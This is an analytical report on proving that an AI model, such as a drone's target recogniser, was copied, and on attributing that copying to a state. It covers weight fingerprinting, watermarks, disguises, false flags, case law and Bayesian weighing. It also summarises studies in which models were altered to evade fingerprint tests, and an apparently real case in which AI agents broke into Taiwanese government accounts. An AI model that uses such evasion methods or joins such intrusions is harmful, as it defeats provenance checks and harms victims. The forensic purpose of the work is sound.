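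Fine-tuning changes the copied weights only gradually. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with six descendants trained on between 5 million and 700 billion further tokens. Direct similarity was 0.93 after 13 billion tokens and 0.53 after 500 billion, in CodeLlama. Llemma, which started from CodeLlama and trained for longer, scored 0.51, about 15 times the average for unrelated models.

HuRef's other measure, which is meant to withstand reordering, did much worse. Its score fell to 0.018 for CodeLlama and 0.016 for Llemma, so both would pass as unrelated. The measure multiplies several sets of weights together, which probably compounds the changes in each. An examiner who used only this measure would miss both copies, although the simpler measure detects them.

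A lower score does not always mean more retraining, either. Liu and colleagues used FNF to compare the chat version of Llama 2 with other Llama 2 descendants. Vicuna scored 0.60 after training on only 370 million further tokens, while Llemma, which had more retraining, scored 0.83. None of these models derives from the chat version, so the high scores reflect their common descent from Llama 2.

The tests of planted marks used far less training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with three passes over 15,000 to 52,000 examples, and their mark never fell below 94 percent. Even at 500 tokens per example, the longest run would come to under 80 million tokens, roughly one nine-thousandth of Llemma's. A rival mark called UTF survived full fine-tuning perfectly in Llama 2 but vanished from the other three models, so a mark that lasts in one architecture may not last in another.

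A developer can make a mark stronger, but this makes the model's writing worse. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) re-examined a mark that changes how a model writes in French. At the recommended strength, the model's perplexity (roughly, how badly its text fits what a good model would predict) rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and another model's rating of its writing fell from 7.8 to 3.7. The damage did not show up in the original evaluation because it relied on tests such as multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell only from 64 to 61 percent. At half the strength, the mark remained detectable after the changes they tried, but perplexity still more than doubled. At a quarter, the mark was no longer reliably detectable. Hwang and colleagues get a better trade-off by favouring only words that were already nearly as likely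 as the model's first choice, and by combining the evidence from many answers.

### Pruning and merging

Pruning that sets scattered weights to zero leaves the other weights in place, and direct similarity stays around 0.96, but pruning whole units renumbers those that remain. If unit 2 is removed, the old unit 3 becomes unit 2, and a position-by-position comparison wrongly matches it with the original unit 2.

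The Sheared-Llama models are the main test of this. Their developers cut Llama 2 7B down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights, trained the remainder further, and then fine-tuned it on conversations. The direct similarities of 0.02 to 0.03 are no higher than the average for unrelated models. SELF, in which a lower score means a closer match, still classed all six versions as related. The smallest one, straight after pruning, only just qualified, with a score of 23.25 against a threshold of 24. More retraining does not necessarily remove evidence, as further training brought this model closer to the original, at 16.8, presumably by repairing some of the damage from pruning.

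One of Tang and colleagues' pruning results needs checking. TrFP gave the 2.7-billion-weight model a similarity of 0.91 to Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned version a similarity of 0.9996. Fine-tuning on conversations seems unlikely to restore nearly everything that pruning changed, and the direct comparison found no difference between the two versions. A wrong file is one possible explanation. Without this result, TrFP's average for pruned models falls from 0.91 to 0.89, so the general finding stands.

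Liu and colleagues pruned more heavily, using four methods to remove half the weights from two models. FNF scores ranged from 0.97 down to 0.5007, which is barely above the threshold.

Merging averages the weights of two or more models. The usual test case is EvoLLM-JP-7B, a blend of three models, and nearly every method links it to all three. But all three were fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so a fourth version that was not in the blend would probably have scored highly too. An examiner should therefore subtract the public ancestor's weights before comparing models. If the blend is 70 percent copied model and the other model contains none of the accuser's private changes, each of those changes should remain at about 70 percent of its original size.

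Detection methods can miss a copied model that makes up only a small share of a new one. Zhang and colleagues mention a model that contains a little of TinyLlama, and neither SELF nor the two rival methods they tested recognised it.

Wang and colleagues merged their marked Llama 2 7B with the unmarked chat version. The mark succeeded on 100 percent of attempts at a ratio of 90:10 and 99 percent at 80:20, then dropped to 58 percent at 70:30. The drop is sudden because the model keeps giving a planted answer until another answer becomes more likely. But 58 percent can still be strong evidence. If an unmarked model had a 1 percent chance of giving each planted answer, and the ten prompts were independent, it would give six or more of the planted answers about twice in ten billion tries.

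### Reordered units and changed architectures

Reordering a model's weights defeats only tests that rely on their position. Zhang and colleagues found a SELF distance of 0.005 after reordering a model with 1.3 billion weights. The distance was at most 0.026 after they disguised the model's attention weights in a way that also preserves its answers.

Zhu and colleagues made a more drastic change to Vicuna, which descends from Llama 2 7B. Working on one of its 32 blocks at a time, they replaced the layer of hidden units with a new one, twice as wide, that they trained from random weights to imitate the old one. Their reordering-proof test still linked the new layer to Llama 2. The result was below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for 30 of the layers. The weakest was about 10⁻²⁶, for layer 31, where the replacement was also by far the poorest imitation. However, the other 31 layers were left in place each time and would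 have been enough to link the model to Llama 2. The experiment does not show what would happen if someone replaced all 32.

SOLAR-10.7B is a real test case for a change of architecture, since its developers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48 and trained the result further. Liu and colleagues report an FNF score of 0.57 between the two models, against 0.32 for a rival measure of internal activity. They count this as a success, but FNF gives scores at least as high to some models that merely share a developer, such as two generations of ChatGLM (0.58).

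Matching the layers individually, as Zhu and colleagues did for Llama 3.2, might settle such a case. SOLAR's developers made its extra layers by using 16 of Mistral's layers twice. If both copies of a layer still matched the same Mistral layer, independent development would be very hard to believe.

### Distillation and training on stolen data

Retraining a layer leaves evidence of copying that distillation does not. The replacement layer has to fit between its old neighbours and turn the same internal values into the same results, which evidently pushes its units into the old roles. A distilled model trains from a fresh start on final answers, so everything between input and output can develop differently.

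Stolen training data leave no clear match in the weights if the thief trains a new model from scratch. Zhu and colleagues' permutation tests found no evidence of copying between their two models trained on the same data. But the p-values from the reordering-proof test, which nobody has proved exact, fell during training from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.027. Four independent random numbers come out in falling order one time in 24, so this may be chance, but it could also mean that models trained on the same data slowly begin to look related. Someone should repeat the experiment with longer training before an accuser relies on that test against a suspect who may have stolen only data.

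Stolen methods, such as a training schedule or a way of labelling images, may leave nothing recognisable in the model. Investigators would need documents, code or a witness to prove that kind of theft.

### Papers that disagree about the same test

Published scores conflict for CodeLlama too, as the HuRef scores do for WizardMath. Tang and colleagues give CodeLlama a direct similarity of 0.53, while Zhang and colleagues give 0.01, taking their figures from the paper that introduced the REEF method.

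REEF compares two models' internal activity, and its results also conflict. For the smaller Sheared-Llama after fine-tuning on conversations, Tang and colleagues report a score of 0.42, which would clear the model of being a copy, while Zhang and colleagues quote 0.97. Scores for unrelated models differ similarly. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.19 to 0.24 between Llama 2 7B and seven unrelated models, but Tang and colleagues used the same collection of questions on other models and found that every unrelated pair scored above 0.5.

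Part of the explanation may be that REEF depends heavily on its input. When Zhang and colleagues switched from those questions to film reviews, the score for the unrelated models Llama 2 and Pythia rose from 0.23 to 0.68.

A robustness figure means little without the false-match rate, because a test that labels every pair a copy will still detect copies after pruning, merging or any other change. In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, REEF labelled every pair as related, including all the unrelated ones.

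### What a disguise can show

Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization do not suggest that anyone wanted to hide something. Missing information about a model's origin doesn't suggest this either, because compiling removes much of that information anyway.

Reordering a model's units is more suspicious, since it doesn't normally improve the model. Examiners can detect it by comparing two tests. If the ordinary permutation test gives a p-value of 0.4 and the reordering-proof test gives 10⁻³⁰⁰, the suspect model's units match the original's but are in a different order. Reordering can still be innocent. Nvidia's pruning software can reorder channels to preserve accuracy, and the company's newer chips, including those in the Jetson Orin, run models pruned this way faster. An accuser should rule out such tools before calling reordering a disguise.

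If no tool explains the change, it suggests that someone expected a comparison and wanted it to fail, but it does not show whom they were hiding from. A contractor might disguise a public model to get around its licence, or to charge an army for work the contractor never did.

A missing watermark is similarly ambiguous. If the weights match closely but the watermark is absent, someone may have removed it, pruning may have destroyed it, or the copy may date from before the developer added it. Registered versions of the model can help determine which explanation is correct.

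Few studies involve an opponent who knows the test. In one that does, Tang and colleagues trained two models to evade TrFP. Similarity fell towards −1, the minimum, on texts the simulated thief had chosen, but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private texts. Stronger attempts at evasion damaged the models. An accuser should therefore keep its test inputs secret for as long as possible.

Zhang and colleagues tried to alter Llama 2 7B so that SELF would match it to Qwen2.5-7B. The distance to Qwen fell only from 57 to about 53, and by then perplexity had reached 4,071 on a benchmark where they considered 60 unacceptable. Both results are encouraging, but in each case the method's inventors ran the attack, and a state with a good laboratory and a few months might do better.

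### How far this applies to a drone

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between one and 14 billion weights. A drone's detector has only a few million, so a maker can retrain it much more thoroughly. YOLOv5's developers trained it on about 118,000 COCO images for 300 passes. An army with 100,000 images of its own could do 85 percent as much training for the price of renting chips for a few days. Llemma's further training, the longest in the table, came to less than 40 percent of the original training.

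Most of the experiments also test one change at a time. A copied detector might go through fine-tuning, pruning, 8-bit rounding and compilation, and then a crash and an imperfect recovery. Changes that do little harm to the evidence individually may do more in combination. ModelDiff's results on 8-bit image classifiers come closest to measuring this, but those models had not been through Nvidia's compiler.

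### What a negative result means

When a test finds no match, it shows only that one kind of copying was not detected, and the examiner may have tested the wrong part of the model. StripedHyena reuses parts of Mistral-7B, and in the first block, Zhu and colleagues found a match in one table of attention weights with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰. The table their permutation test normally uses gave a p-value of 0.72, so an examiner who checked only that table would have found no sign of copying in that block.

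Suppose investigators initially put the chance of stolen weights at 40 percent, distillation or stolen data at 20 percent, and independent development at 40 percent. They run SELF, a test that detected 97.9 percent of related models on one benchmark with a false-match rate of 1 percent, and find no match. The probability of stolen weights falls to about 1 percent, and that of independent development rises to 66 percent. The probability of distillation or stolen data also rises, to 33 percent, because the test cannot detect either.

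That benchmark contained ordinary public models. If disguise and compilation cut the detection rate to 50 percent, the same negative result would leave a 25 percent probability that the weights were stolen and only a 50 percent probability of independent development.

The accuser can measure the test's real detection rate by altering copies of its own detector in the ways it thinks likely, compiling them and running the test on them. If the test detects all of 60 such copies, it probably detects at least 95 percent of copies altered in those ways. It could still miss a copy altered in a way the accuser did not try.

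## Linking a copy to a state

An army can have another country's model in its weapons without having stolen it. Someone with lawful access may have leaked the weights, as happened with Mistral's Miqu, or an ally may have shared them. The army may also have bought them from a broker or taken them from an earlier thief.

Peter Williams, a former executive of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). In February 2026, the US sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero, its head Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates over the theft. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the sanctions as the first use of an American law against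 intellectual property theft. The case concerned hacking tools, but a broker could sell a target recogniser in the same way. Its weights would not show whether the buyer had ordered the theft, known about it, or only paid for a product.

### From the server to the weapon

Incident responders, who investigate break-ins, try to establish who could open the file, when it was taken, which accounts and servers the taker used, and where it turned up next. They also need to know which version it was.

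A small detector is harder to trace than a large language model because, at about 5 megabytes, the size of a phone photograph, it would not trigger an alarm set for unusually large transfers. Records of who opened the file are therefore likely to be more useful than records of how much data left the network. If the thief converted or compressed the file before sending it, a search of outgoing traffic for the original file's hash will find nothing, because the altered copy has a different hash.

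Identifying the version can narrow the search. Suppose a developer's version 41 has the weights 3.2, 4.1, −2.2 and 1, and version 42 has 3.2, 4.3, −2.2 and 1.1. Examiners can calculate how much of that update a suspect model S contains, just as they do for private changes to a public model:

share = Σ (S − V₄₁)(V₄₂ − V₄₁) / |V₄₂ − V₄₁|²

If the suspect's weights are 3.4, 4.1, −2.1 and 1, the share is 0, so the copier took version 41 or an earlier one. If they are 3.4, 4.3, −2.1 and 1.1, the share is 1, which points to version 42 or a later one. Repeating the calculation for each pair of neighbouring versions identifies the version the copier took. Training on similar pictures can make the result less clear, so examiners again need controls, this time trained from version 41.

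Suppose the copy matches version 41, which the developer finished on 3 March. The copy cannot have been made before then, but it could have been made much later, because old versions stay on backups and in weapons. Investigators therefore have to list every place that held version 41.

| Where version 41 was | From | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training server | 3 March | Deleted on 17 March |
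| Contractor's server | 5 March | Still there in June |
| Batch of 60 drones | 1 April | Enemy captured the first on 9 April |

If the accuser recovered the suspect weapon on 2 April, its makers cannot have got the model from a drone captured a week later. That leaves two servers and at most 30 days of logs to search. If each recipient's copy carries a different mark, investigators could then tell which server the model came from. All these dates must come from records made before the dispute.

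### Naming the group

The logs may lead only to a rented server and a false name. To get further, many analysts use the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It describes each intrusion by four linked features: the adversary, the infrastructure (servers, domains and accounts), the capability (malware and techniques) and the victim. For a stolen detector, an analyst might fill in the last three and leave the adversary blank. If the same server appears in another break-in, the analyst can link the two cases and use evidence from one to investigate the other.

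TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the security company groups intrusions into clusters, giving each a temporary name before deciding whether to give it a permanent one. The company expects deception because attackers plant false flags, share infrastructure and use tools that anyone can get.

Recurring infrastructure is usually harder to fake than code. Anyone can paste another group's code into a program, but an impostor has to gain control of that group's server to use it. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that the Russian group Turla had done this, taking over an Iranian group's tools and servers.

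Analysts can guard against such mistakes by comparing competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. They list every plausible culprit and look for evidence against each one. A clue that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help identify the culprit, even if it looks striking.

Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* divides attribution into three levels, each with different uncertainties. At the tactical level, which is technical, investigators might find that version 41 left the contractor's server on 12 March. At the operational level, they might find that a known group took it during a campaign against several drone makers. The strategic level concerns who is responsible, for example whether a defence ministry ordered the campaign, and why that matters politically. Rid and Buchanan argue that "attribution is what states make of it", and that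 at this level it depends on the political stakes.

Contractors make it difficult to link a group to a state. Kang Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that a Chinese group the FBI calls QTFY worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. That client list makes state involvement plausible, but it does not show which client, if any, ordered a particular break-in. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the American agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

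### The false trail in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, South Korea. Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony, and visitors could not print their tickets.

Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* reviews the resemblances that security companies soon found between the malware and several groups' tools. The malware checked for a file whose name resembled one used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, and its routine for wiping files was also similar to Lazarus's. It shared 18.5 percent of its code with a tool used by the Chinese group APT3, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a public program for stealing passwords. One function for making encryption keys had previously appeared only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group. The malware also loaded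 data structures from a public exploit but never used them. Talos concluded that this evidence was contradictory and could not identify the culprit.

The closest match was in the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into a program) writes into most Windows programs. The header lists the tools used to build the program and how many pieces each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware and, as SecurityWeek reported, appeared in no other files in Kaspersky's database. The match seemed to show that the same people had built both programs.

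Kaspersky then checked the header against the program itself and found that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The header indicated a program built from three C++ components with Visual Studio 6, a toolkit from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows library that did not exist when that toolkit came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts rebuilt similar code with the 2010 version, the new header listed 14 C++ components and 99 imports, while the suspicious one listed 3 and 77.

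A second sample supported this conclusion. Someone in France uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its timestamp was about 100 minutes after the attack, and it no longer waited an hour before shutting down the computer. Its Rich header looked genuine, and Kaspersky suggests that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

| Evidence | If Lazarus made the malware | If someone imitated Lazarus |
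|---|---|---|
| Wiping routine resembles Lazarus's | Expected | Expected |
| Header identical to a Lazarus file's | Expected | Expected |
| Header contradicts the program | Hard to explain | Expected from a careless forger |
| Later sample has a genuine header | Hard to explain | Expected from a rushed forger |

The perfect match hardly helps to decide between the two explanations, although it looked like the best evidence. The contradictions do help, but they do not identify the forger.

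The attackers' infrastructure provided better leads. Kaspersky traced a control server in Argentina through a Bulgarian reseller to a buyer with an encrypted email account, who had last logged in from a Norwegian address two days before the attack. In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question, but noted that the attackers' choice of privacy service and hosting company resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. Michael Matonis of the security company FireEye later followed a chain of internet addresses from the Olympic attackers to an operation against the 2016 US election. Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers* quotes Wired's account of his work.

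In October 2020, the US charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer, but notes that the charges are only accusations. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* says the GRU had tried to pass for North Korean and Chinese hackers. Western governments link Sofacy to a different GRU unit, so Kaspersky's early clue had suggested the wrong unit within the right service.

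SecurityWeek reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made its attribution "with high confidence". The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2018 guide to cyber attribution defines three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| High | The conclusion is beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative |
| Moderate | The conclusion is clear and convincing, with only circumstantial support for alternatives |
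| Low | More than half of the evidence favours the conclusion, but important gaps remain |

Confidence is different from probability. In the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the same centre had "high confidence" that the GRU was "almost certainly responsible" for another operation. "Almost certainly" describes how probable the claim is, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind it. Many governments publish neither. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some public accusations mentioned evidence or likelihood.

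### False flags in model files

Descriptive details in a model file, such as its date or training program, are about as easy to forge as a Rich header, so examiners should compare them with the parts the model needs to run. An ONNX file, for example, records which program exported it and which version of the format it uses. If it names a PyTorch release from 2020 but uses a format version from 2022, someone has either forged the record or converted the file later. If a checkpoint names a public model as its starting point, examiners can test whether its weights descend from that model. Consistent details prove little, because a careful forger could use software from the right period.

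A much more convincing false flag would use genuine weights. A state that had stolen a rival's detector could put it in a drone and leave the wreck for a third country to find. Examiners would correctly match the weights to the rival and might wrongly conclude that the rival had built the drone. Because the weights would be real, examiners would find no inconsistencies in the file. Their best chance of detecting the deception would be to trace the supply route of the parts and examine the control program around the model.

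### What prosecutors proved about Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers while pursuing business in China. The case shows how investigators document an insider theft, although the documents concerned chips and software rather than model weights.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Ding, a Google employee, copied material that his job gave him access to. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged employees' file transfers but discovered these uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google then searched his network history,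 and the FBI obtained a warrant and found the files in his account.

Badge records wrongly showed Ding at work in his American office while he was in China, because another employee had scanned his badge at the door. Google discovered this by watching the surveillance video.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the evidence for the link to China. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and prosecutors said he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

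Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the other seven, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Chhabria thought the evidence only suggested that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

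The dates were a large part of the problem because Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, while the evidence of his plans with state entities came from that autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors tried to close the gap by pointing out that Ding downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

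Even a valid espionage conviction would not have proved that China directed the theft. The offence depends on what the thief knew or intended, so a person can commit it to help a government that never requested the theft. To prove direction, investigators would need evidence such as instructions or payments that officials sent before the thief took the files.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the State Department sanctioned his business network. Ding was appealing at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so even the theft convictions may not be final.

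### Do AI agents hide the attacker?

Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace because Chinese developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use of their models. In July 2026, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used.

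Foreign investigators lose a useful source of evidence when attackers use a Chinese provider, which is unlikely to publish findings as Anthropic did about the drone programmers in Russia. A downloaded model that attackers run on their own computers leaves no provider records, whichever country it comes from. Two groups that use the same public agent software may also behave alike, just as two groups that use Mimikatz share code.

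But investigators can sometimes identify the attackers even when they can't identify the model. Lee also reports that the Taiwanese company TeamT5 saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models, so TeamT5 evidently still recognised the groups. Agents need servers, accounts and somewhere to send stolen files, which investigators may be able to trace. Lee also does not compare the examples with similar attacks run by people. QTFY operated for eight years, mostly before such agents existed, until the US seized its domains in August 2026.

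AI may do more to improve false flags. The makers of Olympic Destroyer put a 1998 header on a program built with 2010 tools, then apparently forgot to forge the header in a later version. An AI agent could rebuild the program with the older tools and check every sample before release, even if its operators were in a hurry.

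## Weighing the evidence and the standard of proof

To judge how likely its accusation is to be true, a government that finds a match between two models also needs to know how plausible theft was before the test and how often models match when nothing was stolen. How sure it needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Putting a company on a trade blacklist requires far less proof than a criminal conviction.

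### From a match to a probability

Suppose an army recovers a target recogniser from an enemy drone and suspects that it was copied from the army's own. The numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, the investigators give each of four explanations a starting probability, or prior. They then estimate how often each explanation would produce a match, first if they compare the complete weights and then if they compare only the changes from a public ancestor.

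| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a match, complete weights | Probability after a match | Chance of a match, changes only | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the accuser | 5% | 0.95 | 7.7% | 0.9 | 86.9% |
| Common public ancestor | 60% | 0.95 | 92.2% | 0.01 | 11.6% |
| Distilled from the accuser's model | 5% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Independent development | 30% | 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.001 | 0.6% |

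To find the new probability of copying, they multiply each prior by the chance of a match and divide the product for copying by the sum of all four. For the complete weights, this gives

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.001) = 0.0475 / 0.6183 = 7.7 percent

The match has almost ruled out distillation and independent development, but it hardly favours copying, because models with a common ancestor match just as often as copies do. If the investigators compare the changes instead, the result is

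0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.001) = 0.045 / 0.0518 = 86.9 percent

Even if the model is a copy, someone other than the accused state may have taken it and passed it on. If the investigators think there is a 60 percent chance that the accused state took it, assuming that someone did, the full accusation has a probability of 0.869 × 0.6, or 52 percent. There is a 35 percent chance that the model is a copy but the accused state did not take it, and a 13 percent chance that it is not a copy.

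More work on the match would help little. Raising the probability of copying from 87 to 99 percent would raise the probability of the full accusation to only 59 percent. Evidence from servers or witnesses that raised the 60 percent figure to 90 would raise the probability of the full accusation to 78 percent.

The prior is partly a judgement, so the investigators should see how much the answer depends on it. The next table varies the prior while keeping the other three explanations in the same proportions to each other, and it uses the test that compares changes.

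| Prior probability of copying | After the match | Full accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 7% |
| 1% | 56% | 34% |
| 5% | 87% | 52% |
| 20% | 97% | 58% |

A prior of 0.1 percent might suit one of a thousand foreign models picked up in a routine search, while 20 percent might suit a model from a country whose hackers had recently been inside the developer's network. Investigators should record the prior before they see the test result, or they may choose one that gives the answer they expect.

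The accuser also needs evidence for the false-match rate of 1 percent for models with a common ancestor. If the accuser trains 60 such models as controls and none of them matches, the true rate could still be about 5 percent, which would lower the probability of copying from 87 to 59 percent. The accuser would need about 300 controls without a match to be reasonably confident that the rate is no more than 1 percent.

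### Tests that fail together

Suppose the investigators run a second test, on the models' internal activity. It has the same error rates and also finds a match. If they treat the two results as independent and multiply the likelihoods, the probability of copying rises to 99.8 percent.

Treating the two tests as independent would be a mistake, because whatever caused a false match in one may cause one in the other. If both armies started from a little-known detector that the investigators missed, its traces would appear in both the weights and the internal activity. Suppose 80 percent of the innocent models that match on the first test also match on the second, compared with 95 percent of the copies. The second match multiplies the odds of copying by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, which raises the probability of copying from 87 to 89 percent.

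The accuser can measure how much two tests overlap by running both on the same controls. Evidence with different weaknesses usually adds more than a second test with the same weakness. For example, two armies choosing the same public model does not make it more likely that a log would show an intruder downloading the file.

### When copying counts as the act of a state

The main rules on state responsibility are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001 and explains in its official commentary (International Law Commission, 2007). Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), whose team included Chinese and European lawyers, conclude in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that the articles on attribution reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

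The conduct of a military laboratory is the easiest to attribute, because article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs as the conduct of the state, whatever their rank or function. If the laboratory's staff break into a foreign server as part of their work, the state is responsible for the intrusion even if they disobeyed orders. The state is not responsible under this article if an officer steals the model purely for private gain. A government cannot escape responsibility by declaring that the laboratory is not an organ when it plainly acts as one.

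A private AI firm's conduct does not normally count as the state's. Article 5 makes an exception for bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company polices its trains but not for how it sells tickets. Similarly, a state would be responsible for cyber operations that a firm carried out under a legal mandate, but not for a firm's copying of a rival's model to improve its own product. State ownership alone does not change this, nor would a general policy of encouraging companies to help the armed forces.

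For a contractor, the relevant rule is usually article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a defence ministry tells a contractor to steal a particular detector, the theft is the ministry's act. If the contract only requires a detector that recognises tanks by June, and the contractor decides to steal one, the theft is probably not the ministry's act. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully.

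Control is harder to prove than instructions. In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It found that heavy funding and general control were not enough to attribute all the rebels' acts to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later required only "overall control", meaning support plus a role in planning and supervision. But that case concerned organised armed groups, and Chen and colleagues think it premature to treat the test as the rule for cyber operations. Investigators therefore need evidence of control over the particular theft.

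Article 11 applies when a state adopts someone else's conduct as its own after the event. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that it had become an act of the Iranian state. Praising a theft, or benefiting from it, is not enough. An army that puts a stolen model in its drones is responsible for using it, but it does not necessarily adopt the theft, especially if it says it developed the model itself.

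In their September 2026 advisory, the American agencies alleged only awareness by the Chinese government, and awareness does not meet any of these tests. A government can know what a company is doing without having ordered it or being able to stop it at will. Chen and colleagues list encouraging hackers, funding them and tolerating their activities as insufficient under article 8.

A government that knows about an operation may still be responsible for its own failure to act. In 2021, a group of United Nations experts wrote that a state notified of wrongful cyber activity on its territory should take reasonable steps to end it. But they added that neither the origin of an attack nor a notification makes the state responsible for the attack itself. States describe taking these steps as a voluntary norm, although the European lawyers in Chen and Coco's team believe states also have a legal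 duty to stop an ongoing wrongful operation.

These distinctions can greatly change the probability that an accusation is true. Suppose the 60 percent in the example was the chance that a company in the accused country took the model, and that, if it did, there was a 50 percent chance it acted on the state's instructions. The accusation against the state would then have only a 30 percent chance of being true.

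### Whether espionage breaks international law

To show that a state broke international law by taking a model, the accuser has to prove that the state took it and identify an obligation that the state violated by doing so. The International Law Commission treats attribution and legality as separate questions.

It is difficult to show that espionage violates international law. No general treaty bans spying in peacetime, and states disagree about whether breaking into a foreign server to copy files violates the other state's sovereignty. In wartime, the Hague Regulations of 1907 treat gathering information about the enemy as permissible, and an army can lawfully study a drone it has captured. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets to help companies compete, but the promise did not cover military intelligence.

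The person who steals the model can still be guilty of a crime under the victim's national law. The method can be unlawful for another reason, for example if the intruders damage equipment or hurt someone.

Whether the copying was illegal affects how the victim state may respond. The victim can expel diplomats either way, because expulsion is unfriendly but lawful. It may take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful, only in response to an unlawful act by the state they target.

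An accuser that argues that breaking into a server is unlawful may create a problem for itself, because it may have obtained the suspect model the same way. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and Coco's team argue that a state should not base a public accusation on unlawfully obtained evidence. Their European colleagues think that a state may use such evidence but must answer separately for obtaining it unlawfully. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ condemned Britain's method of collecting evidence in Albanian waters but relied on the evidence.

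### How much proof each response needs

| Purpose | Proof needed | Who has to be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence assessment | No fixed minimum; analysts can report low confidence | Anyone, including a state |
| US Entity List | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | A company or other organisation |
| Criminal conviction | Every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant |
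| International court | Varies with the court and the gravity of the charge | A state |

An intelligence agency could report the 52 percent accusation to its government and state clearly what remains uncertain. The report might justify searching more servers or changing the drone's software, since neither step requires certainty about who took the model.

Governments can also impose sanctions on limited evidence. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls the Entity List standard relatively low and argues that the public evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appears to meet it. The US government need only show that a company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It does not have to show that China ordered those activities.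 A listing is therefore weak evidence that the state was responsible, and other governments should not cite it as if it were a court ruling.

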